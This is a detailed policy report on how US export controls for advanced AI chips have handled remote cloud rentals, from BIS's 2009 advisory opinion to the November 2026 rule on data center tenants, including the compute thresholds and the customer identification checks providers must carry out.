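# Cloud customer identification as an enforcement tool for AI chip export controls

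## Why renting a controlled chip did not count as exporting it

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China and some other countries. The controls apply to the chips themselves, but until November 2026 they generally did not apply to using a chip over a network, so a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Virginia. US officials now want to restrict such rentals, partly through customer identification, which requires companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. How much those checks can achieve depends on why the controls did not cover renting.

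### What the chip controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the EAR cover "dual-use" items, which have both military and civilian applications, and BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each controlled item has a classification number. The two most relevant here are 3A090, for chips above set performance levels, and 4A090, for computers and assemblies that contain them. An advanced AI chip, under these controls, is a processor powerful enough to fall into one of those classes. BIS first controlled these chips on October 7, 2022, and revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

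Three acts can require a license. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A reexport is its shipment from one foreign country to another, as when a server goes from Singapore to Shanghai. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country, as when a Malaysian importer sells its servers to a neighbor. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the EAR cover everything in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign-made items with enough US content, and some foreign products made with US technology. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes to an American design can therefore remain under US rules in a Malaysian warehouse.

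A license requirement differs from a ban because exporters can apply for a license and BIS may grant it. BIS can also change how it reviews applications, as it did for certain chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Since November 17, 2023, whether a seller needs a license to export advanced AI chips has depended on where the recipient and its parent are headquartered, not just on the recipient's address. Under the test restated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a seller needs a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of corporate control, is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A seller therefore needs a license to export these chips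 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. For the most powerful class of chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, liability is strict, so a seller can break the rule without knowing who the parent is.

### Who holds the chip during a rental

Several businesses can stand between an advanced AI chip and the person who uses it. The hardware's owner may be a large cloud company, a specialist chip-rental firm, or an investment vehicle that bought the servers with borrowed money. A data center operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and security, and may house servers that belong to others. A cloud company runs the software that divides the machines among customers, opens accounts and sends bills. A reseller may buy some of that capacity and sell it under its own contracts without handling the servers. The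 end user logs in from anywhere, uploads code and data, runs the job and downloads the result, which in AI training is a finished model. One company can fill several of these roles, and the biggest cloud companies often own the hardware, run the building and sell the service. In this report, a "provider" is any business that rents out computing power, whatever its place in this chain.

A rented chip stays in its rack. The owner has title to it, the data center operator has it on the premises, the reseller has a contract, and the end user has a login. Yet the end user gets nearly all of the chip's useful work during the rental. BIS decided which of these facts mattered thirteen years before it put any controls on AI chips.

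### The opinion of January 2009

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, which it described as storing customers' data and running programs for them. BIS (2009) replied on January 13 with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts one company has presented. Its main conclusion was that supplying computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

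Whether a cloud provider exports anything depends on what it sends the customer. If it sends a controlled program for connecting to the service, that program is an export. A technical manual that is not publicly available is also subject to the EAR. The computation is neither a program nor a manual, so providing it did not count as an export. BIS reasoned that when a customer sends its own results across a border, the customer gets the main benefit of the transfer, so the provider does not become the exporter merely because the work ran on its machines.

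The company had also asked whether a provider must inquire about a customer's nationality. BIS said no, because the service fell outside the EAR. With narrow exceptions, the EAR did not prohibit the service, so providers had no duty to ask.

Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a U.S. person still needed a license for any service, including cloud computing, that the person knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. The EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS also warned that Treasury Department sanctions might require a license for services to some places and persons. The opinion applied only to the facts in the company's letter, including the statement that the provider did not see which application a customer was running.

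Another answer in the letter concerned a rule that did restrict remote access, the use of a computer over a network without possessing it. License Exception APP let exporters ship certain computers without an individual license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, "either physically or computationally". The EAR therefore already limited remote use through a condition on exporting the hardware. BIS confirmed that this condition could still apply after a cloud company took delivery of the machine. But it excused clouds in which a job might run on any of many machines, because the provider could not tell who was using which one. BIS returned to a similar condition on hardware exports in November 2026, when it made the license requirement for shipping chips depend on whom a data center would serve with them.

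### The later opinions

Two more opinions took the same position. *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* under January 11, 2011, dealt with a provider's own foreign staff. A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the EAR treat as an export to that person's home country. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that a provider is not the exporter of the data its customers keep on its servers and so needs no deemed export license for foreign IT employees who can access that data. Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the opinions put the compliance burden on the user, not the provider. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), however, found the 2009 reasoning "a bit at odds" with how export law normally works.

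The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that a customer runs on the seller's server and never downloads. BIS wrote that the user sends data in and gets processed data back, so there may be an export of technology but not of software. Foreign government users could therefore run certain restricted encryption software on a server in the United States without a license, even where sending them a copy would have required one. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* tested this reasoning with the example of a foreigner who runs Photoshop on a distant server and, apart from a slight lag, uses it as if it were on a local hard drive. The post called BIS's position a "literalist view of software exports" and described it as good news for cloud companies. DeButts (2014) thought the three opinions together gave a complete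 account of how a provider could serve customers abroad without export authorization.

Companies relied on the BIS opinions more than their narrow scope justified. As Latham & Watkins points out, each opinion addressed one set of facts, and BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for cloud computing. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, wrote in January 2026 that cloud companies had for nearly twenty years based their compliance operations on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export.

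### Why the law covers items and not services

BIS's treatment of rented chips partly reflected the limits of its governing statute, which mainly covers items. In a recent rule on another subject, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS describes its core power as one over exports, reexports and in-country transfers "of items subject to U.S. jurisdiction". The statute also covers certain activities of US persons, including those restricted by the limits on helping with weapons, but it contains no express general power over remote access. Senator Dave McCormick has argued that BIS therefore "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would grant that authority.

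Export controls are also easier to apply to physical items than to rentals. A server has a classification number, measurable performance, a shipping date and a named recipient, and a customs officer can inspect it. A rental starts when a customer logs in with a password and may last only an afternoon, with no shipment to inspect.

The EAR do regulate remote access to technical data. Under a 2016 amendment, Latham & Watkins explains, a company can store properly encrypted technology on most foreign servers without exporting it, but giving someone abroad the password or decryption key counts as an export. That makes sense for data, because anyone who can open a controlled blueprint has the blueprint. Logging in to a chip, however, does not give the user the chip or teach them how to make one.

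The distinction between renting and exporting is defensible if the danger is that foreigners will copy the item, resell it or build it into a weapon, but much harder to defend if the danger is the computing itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the chip controls have aimed since 2022 to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power they need for the most advanced AI models. A developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on an owned one. Renting is not a perfect substitute for owning, because a provider can end a rental but cannot cut off a server that a customer owns in Shenzhen by terminating a contract. However, this difference helps the US government only if someone has a reason to end the rental, and under the 2009 reasoning no one did.

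### One company, barred from buying and free to rent

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 an AI developer headquartered in Shanghai wants 2,000 advanced AI chips. It is on no restricted list and has no known military customers. If it orders the chips for delivery to Shanghai, the seller needs a license. If its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur orders them for delivery there, the seller still needs a license, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

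Now suppose that a Malaysian data center company with Malaysian owners buys the same 2,000 chips for its general business. BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for that sale. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a separate requirement for Malaysia came only with the rule of November 2026. Some months after installing the chips, the company rents all of them to the Shanghai developer. The companies do not hide the deal. The contract gives the developer's real name, and its Chinese business registration is on file. No chip has crossed a border or changed hands since the installation. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from the opinions of 2009 and 2014 that before November 2026, US controls "did not bar data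 centers from providing remote access" to places where shipping the chips would have required a license. Latham & Watkins notes that users in China could generally access chips inside the United States as well.

The remote-access gap is the difference between the computing power a restricted company can rent and what it may buy as hardware. The developer in Shanghai could rent 2,000 chips but could not buy any unless BIS granted a license. BIS (2026) has in effect acknowledged the gap by presenting its new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the hardware restrictions.

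The hypothetical rental was lawful under the position BIS had published for seventeen years, but a lawyer would have been less sure of that in borderline cases. In 2025, Baker McKenzie reports, BIS warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the work might serve military-intelligence or mass-destruction weapons purposes in China and similar countries. The timing of the purchase could also matter, because the hardware control covers chips destined "to or for" a company with a Chinese parent, in Hogan Lovells' paraphrase. If the Malaysian company had already signed the Shanghai contract when it ordered its 2,000 chips, an official might argue that they were "for" the tenant from the beginning. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects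 that served Chinese companies remotely.

### Who is the customer, and is the rental forbidden?

The Malaysian provider learned who its customer was by asking, but this changed nothing because no rule forbade the rental. A provider can investigate a customer's identity using documents, company registers and payment records. Whether the rental is forbidden is a legal question, and only the government can change the answer, by writing a rule or by granting or refusing a license. A provider that identifies every customer correctly may still rent to all of them if no rule forbids it. Even when the government does forbid a rental, a provider may supply it in good faith because the customer looks like a small software company in Singapore.

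Customer identification means collecting and checking who a customer is, where it is based and who owns or controls it. A provider begins by comparing the customer's legal name, registration number and address with a company register or another record the customer did not write. It then traces the shareholdings up to the ultimate parent and, where it can, to the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It also compares these names with government lists such as BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may supply specified items without a license. Compliance staff call this restricted-party screening. If the customer is a reseller, the provider has to ask who will use the chips. The provider also has to repeat some of these checks, because companies change owners and customers can pass on their access.

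Hardware sellers already have to do much of this. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises exporters to identify a buyer's headquarters and parent company before shipment, because an address in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates does not determine whether the exporter needs a license. A hardware seller can delay shipment until it has this information. A cloud provider that lets customers open accounts online may have only a few minutes to check before they start using the chips, and the customer using an account can change without any hardware moving.

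## What US rules now require companies to know about data center customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the rule, a Malaysian data center company that rents 2,000 chips to a Shanghai developer has a legal reason to ask who its tenant is, and so does the company's chip supplier. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments through January 19, 2027, and decides whether to revise it. According to BIS's press release, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department ordered the rule and wrote it.

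A new section of the EAR, section 744.24, covers rentals. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The same applies to companies headquartered elsewhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered there. Below, "D:5 company" means any of these companies, including those from Macau.

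### The license requirement applies to the chip

Section 744.24 covers chips under classification 3A090 and computers under 4A090, along with related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers products that contain such chips but have an encryption classification, and it excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own subcategory within 3A090. The requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers anywhere in the world. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, an exemption known as de minimis. Sellers cannot use that exemption here, so a US-origin chip stays under the rule after a Malaysian factory builds it into a server.

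Whether the seller needs a license depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a distributor will have trouble claiming it didn't know about a large Chinese tenant that the buyer's website had announced. Even so, this test is less demanding than the headquarters rule, which holds sellers of the most powerful chips strictly liable.

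The rule does not treat remote access itself as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes it that way. The difference matters for customer identification. A company needs a license to move chips or to change what they are for, but not for the act of giving a Chinese customer a password. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not "entirely upend" the position BIS took in 2009, though it "materially narrows" the room that position left. Tying the license to the chips also fits BIS's governing statute, which mainly covers items.

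Some companies therefore need to know about renters they have never dealt with. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan gets an order for 2,000 chips from the Malaysian company. Before November, the server maker had to find out where the Malaysian company and its parent were based. Now it also has to consider who will rent the machines. It can learn that only from the buyer, who may not have signed any renters yet.

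### Tenants who arrive after the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a license when a data center abroad begins, after its chips are delivered, to supply D:5 companies with a significant volume of computing power. Otherwise, a data center could avoid the rule by installing its chips before signing a Chinese tenant. The data center's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" must get the license.

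The legal basis is the in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. A server can therefore be transferred without moving if a new tenant changes its use. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not matter whether the person who now has the chips took part in the original sale. An investment fund that bought secondhand servers from a bankrupt cloud company has the same duty as the first buyer. It is less clear whether a reseller that has never held a chip can be the "other party." A reseller that buys capacity from the data center and passes it to a Shanghai client has caused the change of use, but it may be hard to argue that it transferred the servers, since it never had them.

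Data centers that were already serving D:5 companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to keep serving them. Those that do not "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual because, on this wording, a data center that keeps such a customer past the deadline risks its supply of new chips, whereas a company that ships a chip without a required license has broken the law and can be fined or prosecuted. One possible explanation is that BIS has few other options, since the chips arrived some time ago, perhaps lawfully, and the customer is using them as before, so nobody is making a new export or changing an end use. The practical difference may be small, because a data center that cannot buy new chips may struggle to stay in business. AIAIAI.FYI describes February 17 as the deadline to get a license or cut access.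 It also reports that shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may be completed by December 21, 2026, under what Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day savings clause.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of these older arrangements. BIS had already made a claim about past requirements in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, which stated that the headquarters rule for hardware had been in force continuously since November 2023. Some data centers had evidently received chips without the license they needed. According to Hogan Lovells, BIS told them that the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing those chips "until further notice". Greenberg Traurig says this relief was for bona fide operators who were otherwise following the EAR. It also says BIS pointed companies toward voluntary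 self-disclosure, in which they report their own violations, and took this as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

To get a license by February, an operator with a Chinese tenant has to tell BIS who the tenant is and which chips it uses, and BIS may well want to know when they agreed the deal. The same facts could support a case that the original purchase was illegal because the chips were meant for the tenant all along.

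The lawyers seem to be right on the general point. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself describes section 744.24 as a set of "new restrictions" and a "logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover this conduct. The government has a stronger argument where a Chinese client had signed its contract before the data center ordered the chips.

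### How much computing power is too much

The rule applies only above a threshold, which BIS set at 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance. Total processing performance (TPP) is the EAR's measure of how powerful a chip is. The calculation takes the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, doubles it because each is two operations, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

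TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length)

Chip makers' advertised speeds usually count the multiplication and the addition separately already, so in practice one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and TPP is the highest result across all supported lengths. The calculation must use the speed for "dense" operations, in which the chip does not skip zeros. Some advertised speeds are twice as high because they assume that it does.

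Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of about 15,830, so about 758 H100s reach the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for later Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
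| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | about 15,830 | about 758 |
| B200 | 9,000 at 4 bits | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300, in Nvidia's 72-chip racks | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 50,000 at 4 bits | 200,000 | 60 |

The Rubin figure is the least certain because it relies on Nvidia's advertised speed for running models, and an official classification might use a lower speed. A provider can rent two full racks of B300s to a Chinese company and stay under the threshold, but a third rack would exceed it. A single rack of Rubin chips may exceed it. The Shanghai developer's 2,000 chips, if they are H100s, come to nearly 32 million, more than two and a half times the limit.

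A developer staying under this threshold could train a model using about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a common choice for training. No training run uses a chip's full speed, so this estimate assumes 40 percent, a reasonable figure for a competent team. Training at 8 bits could roughly double the total if the developer kept the same efficiency.

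That is far less computation than the largest models require, but it is still substantial. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly nine times as many, and the biggest training runs since then have used far more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. That work would take about five months on 758 such chips. Because the threshold limits only the rate of computation, a tenant could also keep training for a year.

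The B300 has a high TPP because of its speed at 4-bit arithmetic, but it is no faster than the B200 at 8 or 16 bits. The rule treats 200 B300s and 333 B200s as equal, yet a customer who trains at 8 or 16 bits gets about 40 percent less computation from the B300s. Such a customer might reasonably ask for the older chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to keep D:5 companies from getting enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The 12,000,000 threshold is fairly generous for running them. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that serving all the users of its two main models took about 1,800 H800s on average. A single data center could lawfully rent DeepSeek about 40 percent of that computing power.

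### One customer or all of them together

The license requirement can depend on whether a provider applies the threshold to each D:5 company separately or to all of them combined. If three unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 300 H100s in one data center, each uses about 4.7 million TPP and together they use about 14.2 million. The provider needs a license only if the threshold applies to the combined total, and in that case it has to know where every tenant comes from, including small ones.

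The introduction to the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports both readings. BIS first describes the requirement as covering access for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, but later, in discussing data centers that take on such customers, it refers to "significant volumes of compute to companies". Law firms are also split. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural and advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if the rule counts those customers' combined total. The rule's purpose supports counting each customer separately, since three unrelated companies with 300 chips each cannot train one large model unless they are secretly working together. Neither argument is conclusive,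 so a cautious provider will count all its D:5 customers together.

The count also combines computing power across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites whose network connections let them pool their machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. This stops a provider from splitting a rental between two neighboring sites, with 700 chips in each, and counting it as two rentals. It could also cover a great deal of ordinary cloud business, because the large cloud companies routinely connect their sites and move customers' work among them. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS wants them to add up computing power.

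A cloud customer may reserve 500 chips, use 200 on most days and use 1,000 for one night in March. The provider's count will depend on whether it measures reserved capacity, average use or peak use, and only peak use puts this customer over the threshold.

### What a provider and a chip seller have to find out

The license requirement depends on where a customer is headquartered, but companies must also look at who owns or controls the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", which covers any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. If a Chinese investor holds 30 percent of a Singapore software company whose ultimate parent is also in Singapore, renting chips to the company does not count toward the threshold. The provider still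 has to find out about the investor, presumably because a minority stake may carry control that the share register does not show.

The provider also needs to know who uses the chips through its direct customer, because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access and computing power supplied "to or for" a D:5 company. If the Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s and lets a developer in Shenzhen use them, the data center is supplying a D:5 company, even if it has never heard of the developer. The provider also needs to recognize when two customers with different names belong to the same group, and it has to keep a running total of the computing power that all these customers and users receive.

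Companies in the chain differ in how much they can learn about a data center's customers. A data center that rents out its own machines can see its contracts, its bills and how heavily each tenant uses the chips. An operator that only provides space and electricity for other firms' servers may know nothing about the people who log in. The chip seller is even further removed from those users, yet it is the one that needs a license at the time of sale. It is therefore likely to make the data center answer questions and sign promises about future tenants. The seller can show those promises to BIS, but they will not help much if it had good reason to disbelieve them.

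BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products an online shop displays or which video comes next on a social media app, from the license requirement because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Chinese shopping and video companies that serve foreign users from foreign data centers. Some of those companies also develop large language models, and the chips that rank videos can also train these models. To rely on the exemption, a provider has to know whether its customer is running a recommender system or training a language model, and no company register contains that information. Many providers, like the company that prompted the 2009 opinion, do not see which applications their customers run, partly because the customers insist on it.

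### Five more countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule also requires sellers to get a license, regardless of what anyone knows about the tenants, before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high, meaning the risk that chips sold to one buyer end up with another who could not have bought them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. For the Malaysian company, BIS would see the sale before the chips left the factory and could ask about future tenants then.

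Chips for companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the country-based license requirement, provided that the seller reports the sales. Companies therefore have to establish where the buyer is headquartered to prove that it is American. The exemption does not cover the license requirement under section 744.24, so an American cloud company still has to watch how much its Johor site rents to D:5 companies.

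The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status for that country under US export controls, and may put the companies involved on the Entity List.

Suppliers reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The analysis adds that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. These reports do not separate the effect of the new country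 requirement from that of section 744.24, and both would apply to a Malaysian project with a Chinese tenant.

Most of the world has no such country requirement, because the rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into licensing tiers and controlled the numerical weights of some AI models. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had caused some confusion, because that rule had also moved the older headquarters requirement from one section of the EAR to another. Holland & Knight (2026) report that companies asked BIS whether the headquarters requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that it did.

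According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed the model-weight controls and several license exceptions but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. It also restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. Destination alone therefore does not trigger a license requirement for chips going to a locally owned data center in Japan, for example. The supplier can ship them without a license unless the data center's customers take it over the threshold in section 744.24 or another restriction on a particular user or use applies. BIS can check a supplier's judgment about the tenants of a data center in Malaysia when it reviews the license application, but for one in Japan it will normally not see an application unless the supplier has already concluded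 that it needs a license.

### The conditions for selling chips to China

Ten months earlier, BIS had loosened a related control and made customer checks a condition. Until then, it had a presumption of denial for applications to export certain chips from the United States to users in China and Macau, meaning applicants should expect a refusal. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, BIS now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

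Several of the conditions protect American buyers and don't concern who uses the chips. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment, though it may test only a sample.

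The company that receives the chips must also have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. BIS gives the example of parties restricted under part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List rules. The application must describe these procedures and the site's physical security, and state that the facility will manage and limit the computing power it rents to others for both training and running models. The exporter must also provide a list of remote end users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is. Country Group D:5 is broader and also includes, for example, Iraq and Libya.

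Under section 744.24, a provider tries to find out whether a customer is Chinese. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s already knows that nearly all its customers are Chinese, and must identify the few that US rules prohibit it from serving. BIS is therefore relying on a company in China to enforce US lists against other Chinese companies, some of which may be important customers or have ties to the state. US officials cannot freely inspect data centers in China to check how well the company does this.

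A list of remote users that is complete on the day of the application will soon be out of date, because a cloud company signs and loses customers every week. The list works better for a buyer with a few large tenants. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more license applications a year and used its standard estimate of 29.7 minutes for each, which may be enough time to fill in the form but not to investigate the names on it.

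Still, the January conditions give BIS names before the chips leave, which section 744.24 alone does not. Under the November rule, BIS learns about a tenant only if a company decides it needs a license and applies for one, or if officials investigate.

The two rules also have an odd combined effect. On paper, a Chinese company abroad has a better chance of renting H200s than of owning them. BIS reviews applications to send H200s to a company in Shanghai case by case. Under the Federal Register notice, an application to send the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur still faces a presumption of denial. But if a Malaysian data center wants to buy the chips and rent them to the subsidiary, section 744.24 provides for case-by-case review, although the license for Malaysia adds another hurdle. The difference makes some sense because a provider can end a rental.

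### Rentals that the rule leaves outside

Data centers in the United States are a large exception. The license requirement in section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and a sale from a California company to a data center in Virginia is none of these. Neither is a delivery from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia, since reexports and in-country transfers both end in a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the section as covering data centers "wherever located", but elsewhere in the same document it refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers, which fits the reading that domestic ones are excluded. Nanos and colleagues go further and write that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

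A provider in Virginia could therefore rent 10,000 H100s to the Shanghai developer without a license under section 744.24, and would have no reason under that section to ask who the developer's parent is. The older restrictions on helping with weapons work and Treasury sanctions would still apply. BIS probably did not want this result, since the same rental in Malaysia would be more than 13 times over the threshold. More likely, BIS relied on its existing power over items crossing borders, which it has no occasion to use when a chip stays in the United States.

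Rentals of up to 12,000,000 TPP also fall outside the rule, and the limit applies separately to each data center or linked group. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from a provider in Japan and another 700 from an unconnected provider in Norway. If neither provider had other D:5 customers, neither would need a license or have a way to know about the other rental. The company could not easily combine the two clusters for a single training run, because the chips in such a run exchange data constantly, but it could run separate experiments on them or use both to serve a finished model.

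Chips below the performance limits in 3A090 don't count toward a data center's total, because section 744.24 goes by classification. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay just under those limits, with a TPP of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's. In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, but it did not change the chip's classification. A data center abroad can therefore rent out any number of H20s without adding to its total. The H20 is poor for training large models but better for running them than its TPP suggests, because running them often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

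## Establishing where a customer and its parent company are based and who owns them

A provider must identify which of its customers are D:5 companies before it can count the computing power it rents to them. Identification starts with a form the customer fills in and, if it succeeds, ends with the name and headquarters city of the company at the top of the customer's corporate group. Cloud companies have often collected much less than that. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what they collect before opening an account, the answers showed no common practice beyond an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on cloud customers.

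### The checks in order

The provider first asks for the customer's legal name, registration number, registered address, place of business and payment details. The registration number identifies a company more reliably than its name does. A Chinese company's legal name is in Chinese characters, and the company may use several English versions of it, but its 18-character registration code is unique. At this stage, the provider has not verified any of these details.

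The cloud provider then checks the customer's answers against an extract from the company register. The provider should download the extract itself, because a customer could edit a PDF. The extract shows that the company exists and who its directors are, but not whether it does any business. A shell company has a genuine registration but no real operations, and its registered address may be the office of a firm that lends the same address to hundreds of clients. Registers also tend to accept what companies tell them. Britain's Companies House, for example, had little power to query filings until March 2024.

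Payments give the provider some independent evidence. A transfer from a bank account in the company's own name suggests that a bank has already identified the company. A transfer from an unrelated firm in Hong Kong is a red flag, a fact that obliges the provider to ask more questions before going ahead. Login addresses can also help, but a customer can hide its location behind a relay server, and an honest Singapore company may have engineers logging in from six countries.

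To find the parent, the provider looks up the customer's shareholders. If one of them is a company with most of the votes, the provider looks up that company's shareholders in the register of the country where it is incorporated, and repeats this until it reaches a company that no other company controls. Audited accounts can save a lot of this work, because international accounting standards require a subsidiary to name its parent and whoever ultimately controls it. But many small private companies do not have to publish accounts, and the chain of ownership may run through a place such as the Cayman Islands, where the public cannot see a company's shareholders. In either case, the provider depends on the customer for the missing documents. A registered shareholder may also be a nominee, who holds the shares for someone else, and one company can control another by contract without owning any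 of it.

The best evidence of the parent's headquarters is where its senior managers work and its board meets. A listed company gives the address of its main executive offices in its stock-exchange filings. For a private company, the provider may have little more than a website and the managers' online profiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses "headquartered" without defining it in its summary of the November rule, so the headquarters of a company that has moved could be disputed. The online retailer Shein, for example, started in Nanjing and now gives Singapore as its headquarters, although much of its workforce and most of its suppliers are in China.

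Beneficial owners are people, so the provider has to look beyond the ultimate parent company to find them. Under a common test, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it. The evidence is usually a signed declaration with copies of passports. A customer can lie in the declaration, and an owner can stay below 25 percent by dividing the shares among five relatives. In that second case, the provider has to notice who controls the company.

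Information about where a customer and its parent are based and who owns them can go out of date. The provider can pay for alerts when the customer's register entry changes, require the customer by contract to report new owners, and repeat the checks when the contract is up for renewal. The alerts cover only changes that somebody files. Suppose the customer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Cayman holding company, and an investor sells the holding company to a group in Shenzhen. The customer then has a new ultimate parent, but its own list of shareholders does not change.

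### Four tests of whether a customer is Chinese

Even with complete information, a provider can get different answers depending on whether it looks at the account user's nationality, the company's country of incorporation, the location of its headquarters, or how much of it Chinese owners hold.

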